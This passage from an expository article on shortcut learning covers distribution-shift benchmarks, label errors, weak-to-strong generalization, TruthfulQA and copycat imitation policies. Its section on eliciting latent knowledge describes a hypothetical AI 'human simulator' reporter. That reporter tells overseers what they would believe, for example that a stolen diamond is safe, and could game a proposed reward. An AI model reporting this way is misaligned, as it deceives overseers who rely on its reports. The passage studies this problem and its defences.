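This reply explains how an inverse pattern can go unnoticed, but it can hardly account for the rising lines, since Miller and colleagues deliberately varied the length of training and the settings and found that nearly everything stayed on the line. The size of the shift is a better explanation for those. Teney and colleagues themselves expect rising lines after small shifts and inverse ones after large shifts, and they found some support in results that other researchers had already published. In one set of experiments, methods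 that improved in-distribution accuracy made models worse on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shift was severe. In the same experiments, both accuracies rose on question answering, where the shift was mild.

Since 2025 the debate has turned to the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a shift must meet before it can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these sets are misspecified, meaning that they don't contain the kind of shift they are supposed to test. An earlier paper on the same idea, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal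 Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the shortcut must reverse or become much noisier outside the training distribution. In the linear example, raising the variance of u from 0.25 to 4 would meet this condition, but raising it only to 0.5 would leave the test set misspecified.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to clinical data and then flipped them in the test data. When the shortcut was extremely strong, models trained the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Methods meant to resist shortcuts helped noticeably only in these extreme cases, and even then did far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

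One weakness in the argument about misspecified benchmarks is that a rising line has two possible explanations. The test set may contain no harmful shift, or the models may not rely on shortcuts, and the line alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. A researcher who discards every benchmark with a rising line will be left with cases where shortcuts do harm, and can't use those to estimate how common such cases are. Discarding these benchmarks is still sound advice for someone testing a medical system against a known danger. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the old regularities without anyone designing the change.

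Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, also try to reconcile the promise of causal features with benchmark results that seem to refute it. The measurements themselves are largely undisputed. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together on most of the standard test sets, but not where a feature that training relied on becomes misleading. It is still unclear how often this happens in deployment, and no survey of benchmarks can settle the question, because nobody chose the benchmarks to be representative of deployments.

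### Chest X-rays and the failures that an average hides

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on a large part of it. The most striking example in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes from chest X-rays. The researchers trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four public collections to decide whether a scan shows any abnormal finding, then tested them on 71,433 scans from a fifth collection. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. On 55,000 of the new scans, about three quarters, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on those scans.

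The two figures are compatible because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. Suppose, for illustration, that a better model loses 3 percentage points of accuracy on the 55,000 scans and gains 20 on the other 16,433. Its accuracy on the whole set still rises by about 2.3 points.

To find the 55,000 scans, Salaudeen and colleagues recorded which scans each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a chosen size that made the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible. The search gives each scan a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum near the chosen size.

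A search among so many scans could find a negative correlation that holds only for the models used in the search, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on other models. The result also held, though with a different strength, when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. In random selections of scans, the correlation remained strongly positive.

Wrong labels in the test set are another possible explanation, since a better model will disagree with more of them. The scans that the models got wrong most often had a correlation near zero, which is evidence against label errors as the main cause but doesn't rule out a contribution from them. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were also more common among the selected scans (68% against 61% in the full set), while the share of scans without any finding was almost the same (39% against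 38%). Nobody has identified the cue that the better models used. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that people may be unable to see it, as networks can also predict a patient's race from an X-ray using features that no one has identified.

The same search succeeded to very different degrees elsewhere. The last column below gives the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Test set | What changes from training | Test examples | Largest selection with an inverse relation |
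|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, one of two held-out hospitals | hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| CivilComments (toxic or harmless comments) | demographic group | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | location of the camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS (everyday objects) | from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

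The wildlife photographs give some idea of how the selected examples differ from the rest. The search picked photographs of bobcats half hidden or caught by an infrared camera, while the ones it left out resembled the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. On PACS the inverse relation covers only about 6% of the images, so averaging does not hide a large failure in every dataset. The abstract was reworded accordingly, from an early version saying that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging to the version Salaudeen and colleagues published at NeurIPS, which says that it "can be".

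The correlation improves the model's average performance on the new data but makes its predictions worse for patients with pleural disease, whom a hospital also cares about. Some researchers would say that a correlation that helps on average is not spurious, and they are right if only the average matters.

MIT IMES's article on this work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, points out that once a hospital knows which patients a model fails on, it can try to repair the model for them. The repair is hard to check because the groups that matter are often tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that use shortcuts and chose among the corrected versions by their accuracy averaged over groups. This score was well above the final test result in every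 case, and on one dataset of faces, using it led to the choice of a worse model than was available. With only two validation examples in a minority group, a long search will eventually find a model that gets both right by luck.

### Why training prefers shortcuts

In the linear example, the model learns the shortcut because it improves the fit. Networks also learn shortcuts that don't improve the fit, as in the stars and moons example, where shape alone would have fitted the training data perfectly.

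One explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Researchers had long used it to explain why large networks don't overfit more than they do. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their hypothetical example, a network has to tell white swans from bears. Classifying by colour requires only a simple boundary and fails only on polar bears, while classifying by shape would be nearly perfect but requires a much more complicated boundary.

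A feature's simplicity can be measured by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A *linear* feature needs one piece, because the positive examples lie on one side and the negative ones on the other. In a *slab* feature, the classes lie in alternating bands, and separating five bands takes four pieces.

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the class, but some are simpler than others. One dataset consists of pictures with a handwritten digit above a small photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. The digit and the vehicle each predict the class perfectly, but the digit is far simpler. To see which one a network uses, they shuffled one part among the pictures so that it no longer predicted the class. If shuffling the digits lowers accuracy to 50% and shuffling the vehicles changes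 nothing, the network depends on the digits alone. On these datasets, the networks relied only on the simplest feature. Neither combining the answers of several networks nor *adversarial training*, which adds slightly altered inputs designed to cause errors, fixed this.

There is a proof for one small case, a network with one hidden layer trained on data that contain a linear feature, a slab feature with three bands and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps of training, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. Its weights on the linear feature are large, and its weights on the slab feature are smaller by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

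The first steps of training give some intuition for this. In one class, the three-band feature is always 0, and in the other it is −1 or 1. Increasing its weight slightly therefore helps about as many examples as it hurts, so training gets almost no signal to do so. Increasing the weight on the linear feature helps every example. By the time the network could start using the bands, the linear feature has left little loss for them to reduce.

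The preference can be strong enough to make the fit worse. In another of these datasets, the linear feature carries no information about the labels of a tenth of the examples. A network that uses only this feature has to guess on those examples and can reach at most 95% accuracy, while the slab features allow 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature. Here, a held-out score of 99% would have been good evidence that a network had learned the harder features, the opposite of what it would mean in the linear example.

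In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, and measured how much more models relied on the available one than its predictivity justified. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it. The bias also grew in ordinary image networks when the researchers made a shortcut in the images more available. These results are consistent with earlier experiments, cited by Shah and colleagues, in which training increased a network's reliance on useful features that could already be partly read out of it before training.

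The linear example shows how availability can matter without any change in predictivity. Multiplying s by ten leaves the best predictor's predictions unchanged, because its weight on the feature drops from 0.8 to 0.08. But if training starts from zero weights, the first step makes the contribution of s a hundred times as large as it would have been without the scaling, because the gradient is ten times as large and so is the feature that the new weight multiplies. A linear model that trains for long enough still ends up at the same predictor. A network with hidden layers can fit its data in many different ways, and faster early growth in one feature's contribution may determine which one it learns.

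Large networks usually also fit the training examples that contradict the shortcut. According to Kumar, a fully trained network applies one shared rule to the examples that agree with the shortcut and fits each exception separately. A fixed disturbance of the input therefore flips the network's answer far more often on the exceptions. Kumar used this difference to identify the exceptions in Waterbirds without knowing the backgrounds, and then used them to rebalance the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

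## Learning the labellers' mistakes

Labellers who keep making the same mistake can mislead a model through the labels, just as surgical ink and chest tubes mislead it through its input.

Suppose labellers label 70% of the huskies in a photo collection as wolves. A model that can recognise huskies fits the labels best by answering "wolf" for every husky, because that matches 70% of the labels and the correct answer matches only 30%. It then gets every husky wrong, while the labellers got 30% right. If the labellers mislabel only 30% of the huskies, the model fits best by answering "husky" every time, and it does better than the labellers.

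In general, the best-fitting answer for an input x is the most common label among inputs like x,

argmax_y P(Y = y | x).

Labellers' occasional slips lower the highest possible fit but don't change which answer fits best. A mistake changes that only if the wrong label is the most common one for some kind of input that the model can distinguish from the rest. Such a mistake also recurs in held-out data from the same labellers, whereas a model can fit errors that have no pattern only by memorising them.

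### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used a method called confident learning to choose which labels to check. First, a model estimates the probability of each class for every example, without having trained on that example. The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. If a picture labelled "tiger" gets a probability for "cheetah" above the cheetah threshold, it counts as a probable cheetah. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many examples, starting with those where the probability of the given label is furthest below that of the most probable alternative.

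A model's disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, so Northcutt and colleagues showed flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers judged each example independently. They saw the given label and the model's suggestion, without knowing which was which, and chose one of them, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. They checked every flagged example in eight of the collections and a random sample in the two largest. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

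Errors made up at least 3.3% of the examples on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles from an online game. For ImageNet, the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images. Those 2,916 are about 6% of the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use as its test set.

The true rates are probably higher, because the workers checked only the examples that the method had flagged. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet, spending 67 seconds per image where the workers had spent five, and found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images. This would bring ImageNet's total close to 20%. But more than half of those extra problems were images that fit two labels equally well, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a wrong label with a clear replacement.

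For 1,428 of the ImageNet errors, most workers chose the label that the method had suggested. Northcutt and colleagues ran 34 existing networks on these images and scored each one against both the original and the corrected labels. The table shows some of the results. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers, NASNet-large is much bigger, and AlexNet is older and far less accurate.

| Network | Matches the wrong original label | Matches the corrected label |
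|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 15.3% | 70.5% |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

When the labels were corrected, NASNet-large fell from first of the 34 networks to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Larger networks generally matched the wrong labels more often and the right ones less often. None of the networks had trained on these images, so they cannot simply have memorised the errors. The larger ones may have learned patterns in the training labels' errors, since those labels were produced by a similar process. Alternatively, researchers may have spent years choosing network designs by their scores on these images, errors included. Northcutt and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

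The larger networks still rank the correct label highly. NASNet-large's top five labels include the corrected label for 96.6% of the images, so it apparently often recognises the object but ranks the labellers' answer first.

Network size does not fully explain the scores on the corrected labels, though. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries scored 73.7% and 66.8%, a gap almost as large as the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. AlexNet matched few of the wrong labels and still did worst on the corrected ones, so matching few wrong labels is not evidence that a network has learned the task. The test may also have favoured networks similar to ResNet-50, because a ResNet-50 flagged the images and every corrected label was one it had suggested.

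On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 networks essentially unchanged. The 1,428 images are only 2.9% of the set after removing those without an agreed label, too few to outweigh the larger networks' advantage on the rest. Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier data by removing correctly labelled images at random. If a share N of the remaining images originally had wrong labels, a network's accuracy against the corrected labels is

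N · (accuracy on the mislabelled images) + (1 − N) · (accuracy on the others).

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when 9% of the test images were originally mislabelled, about six percentage points above the actual figure. On CIFAR10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 after a rise of about five points, but that result is based on only 18 mislabelled images.

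The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with the scores in the table. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images, so the two networks can be equally accurate when 9% of images are mislabelled only if ResNet-50 leads by just 0.9 points on the rest. The standard versions of these networks differ by about six points on ImageNet, which would put the point of equal accuracy near 40%. Engineers should therefore not use 9% as a rule of thumb. Scoring against the original labels would not show a change in ranking at any percentage, because ResNet-50 scores higher against those labels on both groups of images.

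### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

Other people could check the ImageNet labels by looking at the pictures again. Christiano and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the labellers cannot see what matters. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and blocks the camera's view with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor has to take the screen into account to forecast the video correctly, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

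The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers that people gave after watching videos. It could learn to match those answers in two ways. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into terms people understand. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. With the screen in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe.

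The simulator fits better than the translator on any training video that fooled the labellers, because it reproduces their mistake. An appendix on data errors discusses what designers could do about this.

Developers could start by having an evaluator compare the reporter's answer with an alternative and assign a loss of 1 only if the answer is clearly worse. The reporter would then no longer be penalised for an honest answer that is worded differently from a person's. This works less well for forecasts. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the vault and it stays, nobody can be sure that 90% would have been a better forecast. Christiano and colleagues think a different design of the predictor can solve that problem.

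A forgiving loss doesn't help when people are confident and wrong. For those cases, the appendix suggests training another AI to point out how a person might be mistaken. People would then often decline to judge, which does no harm as long as enough confident answers remain. But those answers could need to be extremely accurate. If training takes a billion examples and a single error is too many, the error rate has to stay below one in a billion.

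This requirement is easier to meet if the reporter can learn from fewer examples. With 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors in the data. But the methods that speed up learning might also favour the simulator, for instance if they let the reporter share parameters with the predictor. An honest reporter may also need a lot of data if the predictor represents the world very differently from a person.

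Designers could also look for the few examples that cause training to favour the simulator. They would measure how strongly each example influences the reporter's answers in situations where the two reporters disagree, then relabel or remove the most influential examples. The designers must therefore know of some situations where the reporters would disagree.

Removing the errors is enough only if training on perfect data would find the translator, and nobody has a method that guarantees this. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a way to defeat each of the main families. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes but the video doesn't. A simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random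 numbers and picking arbitrarily among the situations a person would consider possible. These failures are hypothetical, since the prize was for methods that would work even in the worst case.

Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to use such a system without a full solution train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if even one of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will probably answer as a person would, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention.

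### Strong students and weak teachers

The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which strong students learned from weaker supervisors' labels, test a version of this problem. The supervisor, a small language model trained on correct labels, stands in for the fallible person. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (reference − supervisor),

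where each term is an accuracy on correct labels and the reference is the student's model trained on correct labels instead. If the supervisor scores 60%, the reference 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of it when predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred.

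When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell, as it learned to predict the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The fall began well before the student had seen every training example once, so repeated examples did not cause it. Stopping when accuracy on correct labels was highest raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. This method isn't usable in practice because it needs the correct labels, and using the weak labels to choose when to stop gains much less.

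The researchers got much better results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it relies on the student's first guesses being mostly right.

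The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to answer science questions using features from inside a language model. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

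"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested what happens when the supervisor's labels are trivial to imitate. It added the supervisor's verdict to each question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although results varied a lot between tasks.

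This last experiment limits what the more encouraging ones show. The students were bad at imitating small language models, which nothing in their earlier training had taught them to do. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may predict human mistakes much more easily.

#### Later theory

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a student inherits in a simple linear setting. They split the supervisor's error into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a part e₂ that it cannot. For a student that fits the supervisor's labels as closely as its features allow, the mean squared errors are

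supervisor: ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²,

student: ‖e₁‖² + A,

where A is the error that the student would have even with correct labels. The student copies e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats its supervisor only if ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one example, Li and Cai compare two sets of supervisors that have the same average squared error of 5. Students trained on one set have an error of 3, and students trained on the other have an error of 6.

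Predictions on unlabelled data do not generally show whether training on a supervisor's labels will lower the error or raise it. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same predictions. Under one, training on a certain supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3, and under the other it raises the error by 1. Finding out which case applies requires correct labels, although a small number may be enough.

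The amount of weakly labelled data also matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that are both linear models with the same features and training rule. If the student sees fewer examples than it has parameters, many solutions fit the teacher's labels perfectly. The training rule picks the smallest, which leaves out part of what the teacher learned. If that part is mostly noise, the student improves on the teacher. Once there are as many examples as parameters, only the teacher's solution fits the labels perfectly, so the student agrees with the teacher on every new input and no longer improves on it.

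More labels do not always hurt. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, extra labels helped in cases where the number of features was what limited the student. But they also cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) on language models, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually shrank the student's advantage towards zero.

Early stopping has some theoretical support too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a particular type of data, that a student stopped early fits all the correctly labelled training examples while its training loss is still large. It also shows that early stopping is not strictly necessary when the data are finite. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses internal activations to decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust.

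### Popular falsehoods in training text

In pretraining, the people who wrote a language model's training text play a part similar to that of labellers. The model learns to predict the next word, so if people often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a good predictor will write that too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high probability under the training distribution. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer multiplication errors but more imitative falsehoods.

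TruthfulQA tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories written to draw them out. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

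Part of this pattern could come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote 437 of them by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly, which is bound to lower that model's score. But GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to filter the questions, showed the same trend, and rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

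The scoring also favoured models that avoided answering, because it counted replies such as "No comment" as truthful, and the smaller models gave less informative answers. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question, but no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

The trend has since reversed. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to human level on their new version of the test. Post-training, such as RLHF, explains part of the change. Models without it score well below chat models of similar general ability, but they too now seem to improve with size, possibly because the training text also contains corrections of popular myths, and a stronger model can better predict from a question's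 wording that a correction will follow. The questions have also been public since 2021, so some models may have trained on them.

High scores on TruthfulQA can also mislead, because the original answer options contained shortcuts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could find the right answer by picking the odd one out. The new version offers only one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that they had not been using this shortcut.

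The new version still leaks some information about which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features, such as an answer's length and amount of hedging, that picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The strongest cue was an opening negation, which appears in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs that leaked most left 476 of 790 and cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915, so the leak probably had little effect on their order.

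## Imitation learners that copy the previous action

A policy trained by behavioural cloning can learn the wrong rule even from an expert who never makes a mistake. Experts often do the same thing for many steps in a row, so a policy that can tell what the expert just did can usually predict the next action by copying it. In a rollout, the policy then keeps repeating its own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020).

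Policies learn to copy the previous action mostly when engineers give them past observations as well as the current one. Past observations are useful because the policy needs at least two camera frames to tell how fast the car ahead is moving. But two frames also show whether the policy's own car is speeding up or slowing down, which reveals which pedal the driver was pressing.

### Why copying fits so well

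Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and in each one the driver either brakes or accelerates. The driver switches pedals only when the traffic light changes, which happens ten times. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at those ten switches, so it matches 99% of the recorded actions. It would do as well on held-out recordings. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own. If the car starts at rest with the brake on, the policy keeps braking and the car never moves.

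A second policy ignores the past and goes by the traffic light, which it reads correctly in 97% of frames. It makes 30 errors on the recording, so it fits worse, but it can drive the car. After a misreading, the car brakes for one step and recovers at the next frame. The copying policy makes only ten errors, but, as with the brake light, they fall on the steps that matter, where the action has to change.

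A policy that has both cues may still ignore the light. Say the light looks green and the previous action was braking. Either the light has just changed and the driver is about to accelerate, or it is still red and the policy has misread it. Drivers switch in 1% of steps, so the probability that this one accelerates is

0.01 × 0.97 / (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.25.

Braking remains the policy's best guess after the light turns green unless the policy reads the light correctly more than 99% of the time. Below that accuracy, a policy that always chooses the most probable action will sit at a green light indefinitely. The recordings contain no evidence against this behavior, because the driver never stayed on the brake for long after the light changed.

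Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found a very similar problem in a driving simulator (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Their policy received a single image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a car that had stopped nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which they call the *inertia problem*. They could not simply remove the speed input, because without it the policy cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. Instead, they trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the speed, so that the policy would depend less on the speed input and more on visible cues such as traffic lights and free road.

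### Experiments that show the policy its last action

De Haan and colleagues, who proposed the brake-light illustration, tested the idea by adding the previous action to tasks that a cloned policy could otherwise learn. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each Atari game had one version with a small number in the corner of the screen indicating the previous action, and one version without it. In MountainCar and Hopper, which didn't use images, the policy received either the previous action or random noise as an extra input. Both versions of each task used the same demonstrations and network design.

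All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra information earned rewards that approached the expert's, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could see its previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one that couldn't, but it also earned a lower reward, so choosing by held-out loss would have picked the policy that played worse.

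De Haan and colleagues planted the cue in these experiments. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V from overhead images. One policy also received the car's own past positions:

| Policy | Held-out perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
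| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Lower perplexity means a better fit. (Ordinary perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures are presumably its logarithm.) The policy with the better fit drove little more than half as far. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so the difference in distance is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the expert's driving during data collection, a common way to show a policy how to recover from errors, but including past positions still made the driving worse. The table doesn't show how the policy used those positions, though copying would explain the pattern.

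The recordings alone may not contain enough information to identify the harmful input. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each input reveals about the expert's action. The two inputs the expert uses carry 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which the expert ignores, carries 0.654. A standard method of causal discovery would check what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. None of the three adds as much as 0.03 bits, and the one the expert ignores adds the most. The current position and speed add so little because they follow almost entirely from the previous state and action. The method would therefore give the wrong result that the expert uses none of the three inputs.

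De Haan and colleagues therefore tested policies by running them. They trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out, and an extra input marked which ones were missing. With n inputs, this gave them 2ⁿ policies, one for each subset. They ran some of these policies, recorded the rewards, and fitted a linear model to estimate which inputs increased the reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs were enough to find the right subset. For the Atari games, they first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 features. In Pong, the selected subset included the features for the ball and the paddles but not those for the number in the corner.

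### Measuring the copying and removing it

Wen and colleagues hid the velocities of six simulated robots and gave each policy the joint positions from two successive frames. They did not add the previous action to the input, so a policy could infer it, like the velocity, only by comparing the frames.

To detect copying, they asked how well a robot's past actions predict its next one. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's. The *action-predictability ratio* is

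log(error on the expert's runs / error on the policy's runs).

A value above zero means the policy is more repetitive than the expert. On Hopper, the errors were 8.60 thousandths for the expert and 1.07 thousandths for the policy, so the value is log 8.0, or about 2.1. The table shows the error ratio before taking the logarithm, followed by average rewards. Higher rewards are better, including on Reacher, where they are negative.

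| Task | Expert's error ÷ policy's error | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the full remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

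The cloned policies were more repetitive than the expert on every task, sometimes visibly so. Some HalfCheetah robots never moved from their starting position, and a Walker2d robot kept its right knee extended until it fell over. Wen and colleagues also report that more repetitive policies tend to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. The evidence is thin because it comes from six tasks that differ in many other ways. Ant has the second-highest ratio, but its policy still earns 75% of the expert's reward.

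History nevertheless helped plain cloning on five of the six tasks, and on Humanoid the difference was well within the noise. Several earlier studies had reported that a single frame worked best. Here a single frame left out the velocities, which are essential for controlling these robots, so the second frame was useful even though the policy partly misused it. Copying the previous action prevented the policies from gaining much of the possible benefit of history, but it seldom made them worse than policies without history.

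The remedy adds an opponent to the training. One part of the policy network turns the two frames into a set of features, and another part predicts the next action from those features. A separate network, the *adversary*, tries to guess the previous action. Training the policy minimises

L = L_next − α · L_adversary + λ · KL,

where L_next is the policy's error on the next action and L_adversary is the adversary's error on the previous one. The minus sign rewards features from which the adversary cannot guess the previous action. The last term limits how much information of any kind the features carry, and α and λ set the weights.

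Removing everything about the previous action from the features would also remove information the policy needs to predict the next action, because the two are usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the next action as well as the features. The adversary can already infer what the two actions have in common from the next action, so the policy gains only by removing what else the features reveal about the previous one.

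On Hopper, plain cloning predicted the next action of held-out demonstrations with an error of 0.89 thousandths. Adding the adversary, without the limit on total information, raised the error to 9.48 thousandths but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. Choosing between these two policies by held-out error would have meant picking the plain one, whose error was about ten times lower. A worse fit did not always come with a higher reward, though. When the adversary did not receive the next action, the error rose to 14.62 thousandths and the reward was lower than when it did. The full remedy, which combined the adversary with the limit on information, reached a reward of 1,086.

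Wen and colleagues also tested whether the adversary had removed information about the previous action from the policy's features. Given the plain policy's features and the next action, a network could recover the previous action with an error of 0.38 thousandths. When the policy was trained with the adversary, the error was 5.97 thousandths, about the same as the 5.00 thousandths from the next action alone. However, the improvement on tasks with camera images was not significant, which matters for driving and for most robots.

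### Causal confusion or covariate shift

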